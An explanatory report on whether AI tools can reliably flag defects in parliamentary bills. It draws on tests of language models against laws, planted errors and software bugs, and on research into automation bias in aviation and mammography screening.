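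The prompt, the written instruction to the model, strongly affects what the model looks for. A developer can ask one broad question about the whole bill or a separate question for each kind of defect. Separate questions take longer and cost more, but they make the model less likely to report easy defects, such as wrong cross-references, while missing difficult ones. Apsakaleidja's four categories would cover most of the defects in the kennels bill, but the missing right of appeal does not fit neatly into any of them.

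The model also needs information about the bill's purpose. A tax on games of skill alone is a coherent rule, and it was an error only because the legislature meant to tax both kinds of game. The clearest evidence of that intent was outside the faulty line, in the earlier drafts and the bill's stated aim.

Giving the model the official explanations would help, but they can contain errors too. One amendment on the Finance Committee's list requires the ministry to analyse the new law's effects by 1 February 2029. The explanation below it gives reasons for an analysis after one year, by 1 February 2027. The final Act keeps the 2029 deadline. A model comparing the two passages could correctly flag the mismatch, but somebody on the committee would still have to decide which date members had wanted.

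Apsakaleidja's severity ratings come from a very simple prompt that asks the model how serious each problem is, and Ilves admitted that some of the "high risk" results were "very pedantic". Severity is often hard to judge from a bill's text. For example, a stray word in the tax rate for online casinos looks like a minor slip to anyone who doesn't know how much money the casinos take. If the software hides low-rated results, or readers never scroll down to them, a correct flag with a low rating is no more useful than a missed defect.

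Apsakaleidja groups its findings under logic, impact and systematic coherence. This makes the findings convenient to work through, but a report arranged around problems doesn't follow the order of the bill and can leave out the sound clauses entirely. Readers also need to know what the software did not check. If they aren't told that the tool had no access to existing law, a committee member could easily assume that it had compared an unmarked clause with that law and found no problem.

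Ilves has considered having the software email committee chairs whenever it flags a serious problem, and joked that a chair who ignored the warning would have no excuse. Such emails would make correct flags harder to overlook, but a chair who received no email might assume that the bill is sound.

### What parliaments run themselves

The Estonian parliament has tried an AI tool for finding documents rather than checking bills. The software company Nortal built a trial version of this search assistant for the parliament's staff and describes it in *How AI accelerates the legislative power of the Parliament of Estonia*. A lawyer types a question, and the assistant searches bills, European Union documents and earlier official answers. It then gives a reply with references to the originals, which the lawyer can use to answer an inquiry or write a briefing for members. The lawyer must already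 have a question, whereas a checker is supposed to raise questions the lawyer had not thought of. Nortal sells the product, so its page is weak evidence of how well the assistant works.

AI tools in other parliaments also tend to do work that is related to checking bills but easier. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses Ulysses to classify and retrieve legislative documents. The UK House of Commons uses software to flag parliamentary questions that may duplicate earlier ones. A clerk can judge each flag by reading two short questions side by side, but there is no such quick test for whether a delegated power is too wide.

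Adoption figures may therefore overstate how many legislatures use AI to check bills. In the survey that Bar-Siman-Tov cites, the 3% that used AI to draft bills or manage amendments amounts to three or four institutions. Neither task is the same as looking for defects, so even fewer may have checked bills. A parliament that reports using AI may only use it to transcribe speeches or translate documents.

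Official figures can also exclude AI use that no parliament has organised. Estonian officials tried Apsakaleidja on their own bills without waiting for an institutional decision, and any adviser with access to a general-purpose model can paste in a clause and ask what is wrong with it. Committee members might then unknowingly receive comments that came partly from AI.

In the United States, AI has already reached the people who prepare bills in another way, through the AI-written drafts that The Next Web described. These add to a load of about 390 bills per attorney over two years in the House of Representatives' drafting office. An attorney who receives a finished-looking draft has to check its references and definitions, and may also have to work out what the member wanted. An attorney who writes the first draft discusses this with the member before starting.

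Checking software might relieve some of this pressure, but its review would not be independent if it used the same model that wrote the draft. The model could repeat an error it made about an existing Act while drafting, and so fail to flag the faulty clause.

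## Which defects do language models catch, and which do they miss?

No one seems to have published figures on what share of the defects in parliamentary bills language models catch. Tests on other rules and documents suggest that recent models usually detect a contradiction when given both passages. They are less reliable when they have to find the passages themselves, and they often fail to detect omissions.

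### Tests on laws and bills

A Greek study comes closest to how a committee would use an AI checker. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) gave Meta's model Llama 3.3 the 20 laws that Greek members of parliament had mentioned most often in debates in 2025. The model reported 312 ambiguities, about 16 per law. It classed 45% as vague terms, 25% as details left to future ministerial decisions, 18% as circular references and 12% as contradictions.

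No legal expert has checked these flags, so nobody knows how many were false alarms or how many defects the model missed. The shares hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test on five of the laws, but a model can repeat its mistakes. The researchers also ran a simple program that searched the laws for 59 patterns, such as "reasonable period", and flagged 214 passages. Its results matched the model's on more than 70% of the vague terms and delegations, so a word search could have found much of what the model reported in those categories.

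*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) gave six models descriptions of 15 Romanian legislative changes and asked for the likely official reasons behind each one. A language model scored the answers for closeness to the real explanatory memoranda. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two GPT-5 models averaged above 4.6 out of 5, and three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4. The models did well on routine proposals but invented plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. Haiku often identified the right arguments but supported them with wrong dates or made-up article numbers. The scores measure how well a model can state the case for a bill, which a scrutiny committee already gets from the bill's sponsor, rather than find its defects.

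*Unconstitutionality Prevention in Bills* (Corazza, Bresciani and colleagues, 2025) presents a risk index for Italian bills. The software finds the ten Constitutional Court rulings most similar to a bill and calculates what share of them found something unconstitutional, giving closer matches more weight. A constitutional lawyer judged whether the rulings were relevant to ten sample bills, which tests the search but not the risk score. A bill that repairs a law the Court has struck down would probably resemble the rulings against that law, so it could get a high risk score even though it fixes the problem.

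Italiani, Moro and Ragazzi (2026), in *Clash-of-Leges*, collected 632 real conflicts between laws from Italian Constitutional Court rulings. For comparison, they used pairs of provisions that someone had challenged without success, which are harder to classify than unrelated laws. They concluded that the models they tested would need significant improvements for practical use. These models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the result does not show what the strongest models can do.

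In *TypedCSIP*, Liu and Tan (2026) trained a small classifier to compare Chinese rules with the higher laws they must comply with. It labels each pair as having no conflict or a conflict over responsibility, conditions, sanctions or definitions. Of the 696 test pairs, 574 contained a conflict, but most pairs of provisions in a real body of law are compatible, so a good score on this test would not guarantee few false alarms in ordinary use.

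### Recognising a conflict and finding one

Police rules offer better evidence on contradictions. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system that a US police department is piloting on about 84 policy documents with nearly 20,000 sections. Two sections conflicted, for example, because one required two hours of refresher training a year and the other required four.

The researchers tested the system on 26 pairs of conflicting sections. Its Claude models recognised 23 of the conflicts when given the right section and a short list of rules that included the conflicting one. Llama 3.3 also recognised 23 when given only the two sections and a four-line prompt. The Claude system caught 16 when it had to compare the two whole documents. A cheaper version, which searched the entire collection for similar wording and then judged each match, caught an estimated 42% to 46%.

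A search for similar wording can miss conflicts. One rule barred narcotics officers from wearing uniform off duty, while another required uniform on extra-duty jobs, but the search did not match them because they shared too little language. The test was limited because it had only 26 conflicts and because a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the pairs, with people checking only the disputed ones.

Luukas Ilves's test on the Estonian gambling tax was close to the easier version of this task, because he gave the models the existing law along with the amendment, so they did not have to search the statute book.

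A committee's checker would often have to find the relevant higher law itself, and it could fail at that step before it judged any conflict. In *SLARD*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested methods of matching Chinese rules to the higher laws that govern them. The best method ranked the right article first only 47% of the time.

Whether a model reports a defect also depends on what it is asked to do. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) reports tests of six models on tax cases with contradictory facts. The strongest models reported the contradiction when asked to check the facts, but when asked to calculate the tax, they gave an answer without mentioning it. The contradictions were in the taxpayers' circumstances, not in the law, but an adviser who asks a model to summarise a bill should not assume that it will mention any contradictions in the text.

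### Planted errors and real software bugs

A catch rate is easier to calculate when researchers plant the errors themselves. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set proved too easy, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting important information. The table shows eight of the systems tested, including the best and the worst.

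| System | Run in 2026 | Errors caught out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial reviewer | June | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | June | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 |
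| Reviewer3, a commercial reviewer | June | 30 | 125 |

Differences of a few errors mean little in a test of this size. Systems that made more comments also tended to catch more errors, so high scores may partly reflect the number of comments. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and used a model to match comments to the planted errors, with only spot checks by a person. Real papers may also contain a different mix of errors.

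*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted 713 serious errors in machine learning papers. The best model, GPT-5, included the planted error among its ten suggestions in 39% of cases. The rise from 39% to 71% doesn't measure progress, because GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each paper in Litvak's study, compared with GPT-5's ten.

The evidence of progress is better in software. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 proposed code changes, each containing a bug that developers later found and fixed. The agents could search the rest of the project and run code. The share of bugs that agents caught in their top five comments rose from 48% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, to 72% with Claude Opus 5, released in July.

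A code change is like an amending bill because its effect depends on a much larger text that it only partly quotes. Agents did worse on long changes. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines alone. In two large private projects, where fewer bugs were visible this way, performance fell by up to 25.5%. A bill checker may likewise struggle most with long bills that amend several Acts, which are also the hardest for a committee's staff.

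Some agents missed bugs because they relied on a misleading description of the change. A model given a government's explanatory memorandum could miss defects in a bill for the same reason.

### Why missing provisions are hard

All the systems missed the same seven of Litvak's 100 errors, and all seven were deletions. In one of the seven, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether they had, because researchers who test many things can choose to report only the results that suit them.

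Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had a GPT model rate notes of medical consultations against the transcripts. Some notes had a fact removed, and others had a false statement added or a true one altered. Across eight versions of the test, the model rated the faulty note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of cases when a statement had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. A Gemini model showed the same gap. The researchers did not let these models reason at length before answering, so the results may understate what a slower and more expensive check could do.

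A model can check a false statement against the transcript, but it has no passage to check when a fact is missing. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, AbsenceBench, in which models were much worse at spotting deletions than insertions, even when they had both the original and the edited text. The models did better when researchers marked each deletion, but a reviewer who doesn't know where the gaps are can't add those markers.

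Asking the model eight times helped only slightly. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one worked better. A system that did this in separate steps caught 25% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct notes. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

Somebody has to list what a bill should contain, because there is no transcript to compare it with. For the kennels bill, a tool could list every decision the council can make about a licence, then check that the bill provides an appeal against each one. A committee's published principles would be a sensible source for such checks, but the method can't find a missing provision that nobody thought to put on the list.

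Some missing provisions are mentioned elsewhere in the bill. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test based on contracts, distinguishes terms that another clause mentions but does not define from terms that only outside law requires. If the kennels bill mentioned "an appeal under section 9" and had no section 9, a model could follow the reference and find the gap. But a mention elsewhere can also mislead a model. Fox and colleagues found that models did little better than chance when another part of the note still stated the missing fact. A model might therefore miss the lack of an appeals provision if the clause on fees mentioned appeals in passing.

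The Estonian error was partly a missing provision, because it left online games of chance without a tax rate for 2026. But the cause was an extra word in a line that the models could compare with the existing law and with the lines for later years. Asking a model to apply the law might expose similar gaps. *Solving versus Verifying* reports tests in which models usually declined to answer when a case lacked a necessary fact. A model asked to calculate an online casino's tax for 2026 might also have stopped when it found no rate.

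People may not have the same trouble with omissions. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors checking AI-written messages caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of other errors. The task was different, so this is only a hint that human readers could be most useful for finding omissions, which are the models' weakest area.

### False alarms and pedantic ratings

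Models can also report many contradictions that do not exist. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), models flagged 120 contradictions in ten companies' privacy policies, and the researchers accepted 18 after checking by hand. A committee adviser with a similar list would dismiss five or six false alarms for every real contradiction.

Baker and colleagues deliberately set their system to flag too much because they considered a missed conflict worse than an unnecessary warning. This may suit a police department revising two documents, but a small secretariat with a 200-page bill has less time to check false alarms.

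In the Greek study, the model sometimes flagged standard legal phrases as vague. The researchers also expect it to mistake some delayed start dates for contradictions. An experienced drafter could dismiss such flags quickly, but a new committee member might not recognise them as routine.

Measuring false alarms properly requires texts without the defect. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes an experiment with 16 contradictions planted in four long documents, plus a copy of each document without them. The same approach would work with bills, but a real bill may already contain defects, so an expert would have to check any unexpected flags.

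Severity ratings like the pedantic ones Ilves noticed are a separate problem, because models often disagree about what is important. When Fox and colleagues asked two leading models to grade the same medical details, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.66 with written grading rules, though this second test used different models and items. A committee could therefore define severity using its own grounds, for example ranking a power to enter homes above an inconsistent heading.

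Ranking worked better in the software tests. Of the bugs that agents caught, 89% appeared in their first three comments. Programmers probably agree more about which bugs are serious than legislators do about which clauses are.

### Using several models

Together, Litvak's systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best single system caught 71. General-purpose models caught 91 of those 93. Running the same model three times found no extra errors, so the gain came from using different systems. Differences in training and instructions may explain why the systems caught different errors.

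Pooling also gives people more to read. The 11 systems in Litvak's full results made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper before duplicates were removed. Shortening such a list by keeping only the flags on which all models agree can discard real defects. In the privacy policy test, it would have discarded all 18 real contradictions, because none of them was flagged by every combination of model and prompt.

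Adding agents is not always worth the expense. In the software tests, using several agents improved performance by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. A single agent's performance improved by 5.8%, at only 10% more cost, when its prompt encouraged it to explore more.

Adding models does little to catch errors they all miss, such as Litvak's seven deletions, but people might catch some of them. Yang and colleagues calculated that human reviewers and the best agent together would catch 82% of the software bugs, compared with 72% for the agent alone and 50% for the people alone. But the calculation combines separate reviews, so it assumes that people would have found the same bugs if they had seen the agent's comments.

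### Evidence for each kind of defect

Finding a relevant clause can be much easier than judging it. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes STARA, a research tool that searches large legal codes for provisions of a given kind, such as federal crimes. STARA found nearly all the relevant provisions, including hundreds missing from the best human lists. A similar tool could probably list every clause that lets a minister make regulations, but somebody would still have to decide which powers are too wide.

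The ratings below concern whether models find each defect in bills, and allow for how different the test material was.

| Kind of defect | Strength of evidence | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cross-reference | None | Antonakaki and Ioannidis counted flags for circular references, but no expert checked them. |
| Contradiction, with both texts supplied | Moderate | Models recognised 23 of 26 conflicts between police rules in tests by Baker and colleagues. |
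| Contradiction, when software must find the other text | Moderate, for partial success | The same researchers' systems caught between 42% and 62% of the conflicts. |
| Vague term | Weak | Llama 3.3 flagged many in Greek laws, without an expert check. |
| Over-wide delegated power | Weak for finding powers, none for judging their width | *Benchmarking Legal RAG* covers searches for other kinds of provision. |
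| Rights problem | Weak | Italiani and colleagues tested small models on constitutional conflicts, and Corazza and colleagues tested a search for relevant rulings. |
| Missing provision | None on bills; moderate evidence elsewhere that models often miss gaps | Fox and colleagues used medical notes, and Litvak used psychology papers. |
| Bad policy effect | None | Lucau and Voicu tested whether models could reproduce official reasons, not predict effects. |

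## What did aviation experiments find about people who work with automated warnings?

In the best-known aviation experiment on automated warnings, students with a warning aid did better overall than students without one, but they missed far more of the events that the aid failed to flag.

### With and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published this experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in the NASA report. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

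There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions on another six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

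The first row is strong evidence of omission errors. Both groups had the same gauges and map, so the aid must have caused most of the gap between 3% and 41%.

With the aid, students responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events and about 6 fewer of the other 12. At those rates, an aid that was wrong on more than about one event in five would have done more harm than good, if students had trusted it just as much. This figure is rough, partly because the researchers scored the two sets of events differently. It also depends on how well people do unaided, because a flagging tool has more room to help people who miss a lot. The students handled 84% of events without help, while the human reviewers in the software study by Yang and colleagues caught only half of the bugs.

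On average, students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overestimating its reliability doesn't explain their errors. But those who felt it let them hand off responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

The aid didn't free students to do other things better either. They followed the target no more accurately than the unaided group and found the work just as hard. There was no sign in this experiment of the benefit that supporters of flagging hope for, which is that software will leave people more time for questions of judgement.

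### Pilots and pairs

The students took part for course credit, and people with more training or more at stake might have been more careful. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues therefore tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and gave them opportunities to make both kinds of error.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew how to verify the warning but didn't, so a committee should not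 assume that advisers will check every flag because they know they should.

Skitka's second experiment is closer to committee work because it tested whether a second person helps. It used the same flight tasks and a similar aid, with 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either number.

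One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share the task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes of light made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. Another is that the co-pilots were busy with 75 multiplication problems the researchers had also given them. A parallel NASA study found the same errors in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

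Both people in each pair could see the aid's messages, so the experiment did not test pairs in which one person worked without them. A committee might benefit most from that arrangement, with one person reading the bill without seeing the flags.

The researchers also tried to reduce the errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages had no effect, and telling students that they must verify every message did not significantly help. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59. Nothing the researchers tried significantly reduced omission errors.

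### Compliance and reliance

People can trust a warning system in two ways, which Meyer called compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting when a warning sounds, and reliance means relaxing when there is no warning. An adviser who treats a flag as a real problem is complying with the tool, and one who reads an unflagged clause less carefully is relying on it. Too much compliance leads people to act on false warnings (commission errors), and too much reliance leads them to miss problems the system didn't flag (omission errors).

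In theory, false alarms should make people comply less and misses should make them rely less. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. The students followed a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read, and had to report when it left its safe range. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure. The detection score in the table measures how well students told failures from normal readings.

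| Type of aid | False alarms | Misses | Time to report a failure after a correct warning | Detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds, on matching trials | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |

Students whose aid often missed failures responded to its warnings as quickly as those with the perfect aid, but they stopped assuming that no warning meant no failure. They checked the gauge themselves and overlooked only 5% of the failures that the aid had missed. This checking made their steering worse.

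False alarms reduced compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct warning as those with the perfect aid, probably because they were double-checking the gauge. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms. False alarms also reduced reliance. The students steered worse before any warning had sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge even though this aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, and may conclude that the whole system is error-prone.

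Despite this extra watchfulness, students with the false alarms were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. An adviser who grows suspicious of a tool might likewise read the unflagged clauses more closely, but dismissing its false alarms would take some of the time needed for that reading.

Misses changed the students' behaviour because the students knew about them. The researchers told them in advance which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed red after every wrong answer. A committee gets no such feedback. An adviser can recognise a false alarm as soon as they open the relevant Act, but if the tool misses the lack of an appeal in the kennels bill, the committee may find out only when an owner loses a licence. A tool's misses may therefore do little to reduce a committee's reliance on it.

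In an earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, people only partly adjusted to how trustworthy the warnings were. They kept responding to invalid warnings throughout, and found them especially hard to ignore when the display combined the warning with the information they were judging. For the same reason, flags highlighted in the text of a bill might be harder to dismiss than flags on a separate list, although a bill gives a reader much more to weigh than those displays did.

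### Why people overlook rare misses

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied how people's alertness changes as they work with automation. Forty people flew a simulator in four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

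After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people using one whose reliability changed. Some people in the constant group had a routine with low reliability, so a consistently poor record did not keep people as alert as a changing one. A flagging tool whose reliability varies little between bills could similarly make its users worse at noticing the defects it misses.

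The effect disappeared when people's only task was to watch for malfunctions. They then detected malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. An adviser with a free day to read one bill may resemble this group, while an adviser with five bills to cover before a meeting is more like the people who also had to steer and manage fuel.

People can also overlook errors when automation almost never fails. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Of the participants, 67% identified the false alarm but only 34% identified the miss. People who failed to notice the errors trusted the system more afterwards, while those who noticed them trusted it less.

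A reader who overlooks one defect the tool missed may therefore become more likely to overlook the next. The study had no group with a less reliable system, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the system's near-perfect record. But in Skitka's first experiment, people whose aid announced 94% of events overlooked 41% of the events it missed, compared with 5% for the group whose aid missed most failures. The two groups had different tasks and instructions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

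If the same pattern holds for bills, a better tool would miss fewer defects, but readers would catch a smaller share of the ones it missed. Together, the tool and its readers could still catch more defects, because fewer would be left for readers to find. The danger is greatest for defects the tool consistently misses, such as missing provisions, because readers who see it do well on other defects could stop looking.

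### Carelessness or a sensible use of time?

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both kinds of error in terms of attention. When automation seems reliable and other work is pressing, people check the underlying information less. Usually nothing goes wrong, which strengthens the habit, and only a failure they notice weakens it. Sibley's findings on trust fit this account well.

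Parasuraman and Manzey also argued that people can look at the right information without taking it in. An adviser might open the animal welfare Act to check a flagged conflict, expect to find it, and read past the amendment that removed it. A record that the adviser opened the Act would therefore be poor evidence that they checked the flag properly.

Critics of the word "complacency" object that checking a reliable system less often can be a sensible use of time. A pilot who stares at a gauge that rarely needs attention neglects the steering, which always needs it. Even the best pattern of checking will occasionally miss a failure, so a missed failure alone does not prove complacency. Researchers also have to show that people checked less than they should have.

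*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this comparison. The model calculates how often people in a flight simulation should check each task, and assigns a penalty to their actual pattern of checking. In the model, the best pattern did not depend on the automation's reliability. When the researchers applied it to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation had a higher penalty. This is evidence that they were not simply using their time well, but the result depends on the weight given to a missed malfunction relative to poor performance on other tasks.

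A committee would have to make a similar judgement about defects. Starting with the flags is probably sensible for a member who wants to find as many defects as possible in one hour. It looks worse if the flags are mostly wrong cross-references and the unflagged clauses include a power to enter homes without a warrant. Starting with the flags can also be reasonable for each member but bad for the committee, if all of them skip the unflagged clauses because they assume somebody else has read them.

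### Differences between flying and reviewing bills

The general pattern probably applies to committees better than the error rates do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that automation bias persists with current AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

Expertise may reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who are paid to finish tasks quickly and had no stake in the result. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Committee lawyers may therefore rely on a tool less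 than students do. But the pilots who shut down a working engine were also experts doing a familiar job, so expertise does not reliably prevent automation bias.

Committees usually have more time than pilots, but this may help less than expected. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that earlier research disagrees about whether time pressure increases automation bias. It adds that the bias can appear even when people have only one task, perhaps because the computer's output is hard to verify. This qualifies the reassuring result from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh.

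A clause in a bill is much harder to check than a cockpit gauge. The students could read a gauge at a glance and knew it was accurate. To check an unflagged clause, an adviser may have to read the definitions, the explanatory memorandum and another Act. Advisers therefore have more reason to skip the check, and may well make more omission errors when they are short of time.

The flight tasks also had known right answers, so the experiments are more relevant to technical scrutiny than to policy scrutiny. Members have reasons to question the £2,000 kennel fee whether or not a tool flags it, because kennel owners will write to them about it and the opposition may attack it. A missing appeal provision is less likely to attract that kind of attention before the bill passes.

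## What happened when software began marking findings for doctors?

Doctors who read breast X-rays have used flagging software since the late 1990s. The early versions brought little benefit in ordinary clinics. But in a large Swedish trial of a newer system, radiologists found more cancers while doing 44% less reading.

### The first marks on X-rays

Screening programmes take breast X-rays, called mammograms, of women who have no symptoms. Radiologists check the mammograms for signs of cancer and recall some of the women for further tests. Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram and leaves the radiologist to decide whether to recall the woman.

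The US Food and Drug Administration approved this software for mammography in 1998. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, covered it by 2002, and in 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

In an early test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without the software's marks. Thirty-one of the mammograms were from women whose cancer was found only later, after radiologists had judged the scan normal. With the marks, the radiologists identified 42% of these cancers, up from 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer, up from 17%. The software had put at least one mark on 82% of the healthy women's scans, so a mark was very weak evidence of cancer.

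About a quarter of the women in that test had cancer, compared with roughly 7 in 1,000 in ordinary screening. If the changes in the test carried over to ordinary screening, radiologists would recall about 100 more healthy women for every extra cancer they found. This estimate is rough because the cancers in the test were unusually hard to see. Defects are probably much more common in bills than cancers are in screening, so a bill checker with the same error rates would waste less of its users' time.

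In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues, some of whom later wrote the 2009 analysis of alerting systems, studied what happens when the software is wrong. They showed 60 cases, half of them cancers, to 20 trained readers who could see the software's marks and another 19 readers who could not. They deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. The readers with the software detected fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for the cancers it had not marked correctly. The two groups were different people, so some of the gap could reflect differences in skill.

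A more recent experiment avoided that problem by having the same ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examine 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), reports that the typical reader detected 71% of the cancers the AI missed when working unaided, but only 39% when using the AI. The study was small and contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would. Still, it found the same kind of omission error as Skitka's flight experiments, this time among professionals doing a version of their own job.

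Stronger warnings may help. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that telling people about the software's drawbacks had no effect, but a more forceful warning with fuller instructions reduced their over-reliance on it. Skitka's instructions to verify every message had done little.

Results from ordinary clinics were disappointing. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied US clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall with the software. Biopsies, in which a doctor removes tissue for testing, rose by about a fifth, but the number of cancers found did not change significantly. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) examined the mammograms of more than 320,000 women and found that radiologists detected 85% of cancers with the software and 87% without it. Neither study assigned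 the software at random, so differences between clinics could have affected the results. But Lehman's team also found that radiologists who read some scans with the software and some without it detected fewer cancers when they used it.

### What the Swedish trial did differently

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial enrolled about 106,000 women in Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Researchers randomly assigned half to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. For the other half, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

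The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues). They cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women.

| Outcome | With AI support | Standard double reading |
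|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This is strong evidence that the new arrangement did not make screening worse, but weaker evidence that it reduced missed cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as a reduction, but the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without could easily be chance.

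The rise in detected cancers is unlikely to be chance, but some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women. The trial did not measure how many were harmless or how many women died from breast cancer. Reassuringly, the share detected at screening rose for invasive cancers, which can spread, but not for cancers still confined to where they began.

Better software probably explains part of the contrast with the early clinics. The old software marked most healthy women's scans, while the version in the Swedish trial concentrated cancers in its highest risk score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, this version gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had detected. A newer version raised that figure to 93.5%, but both versions gave the highest score to about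 45% of interval cancers. The newer version had therefore improved mainly at spotting cancers that radiologists already found. A bill checker could improve in the same way, catching more wrong cross-references but still failing to notice when a bill lacks an appeal provision.

The other big change was that low-risk scans no longer got a second reading. A radiologist still read every scan, but a 44% cut in reading implies that only about one scan in nine had a second reader. On a committee where one adviser reads the whole bill, there may be no second reading to cut, and if the adviser used a risk score to skip clauses, nobody would read them.

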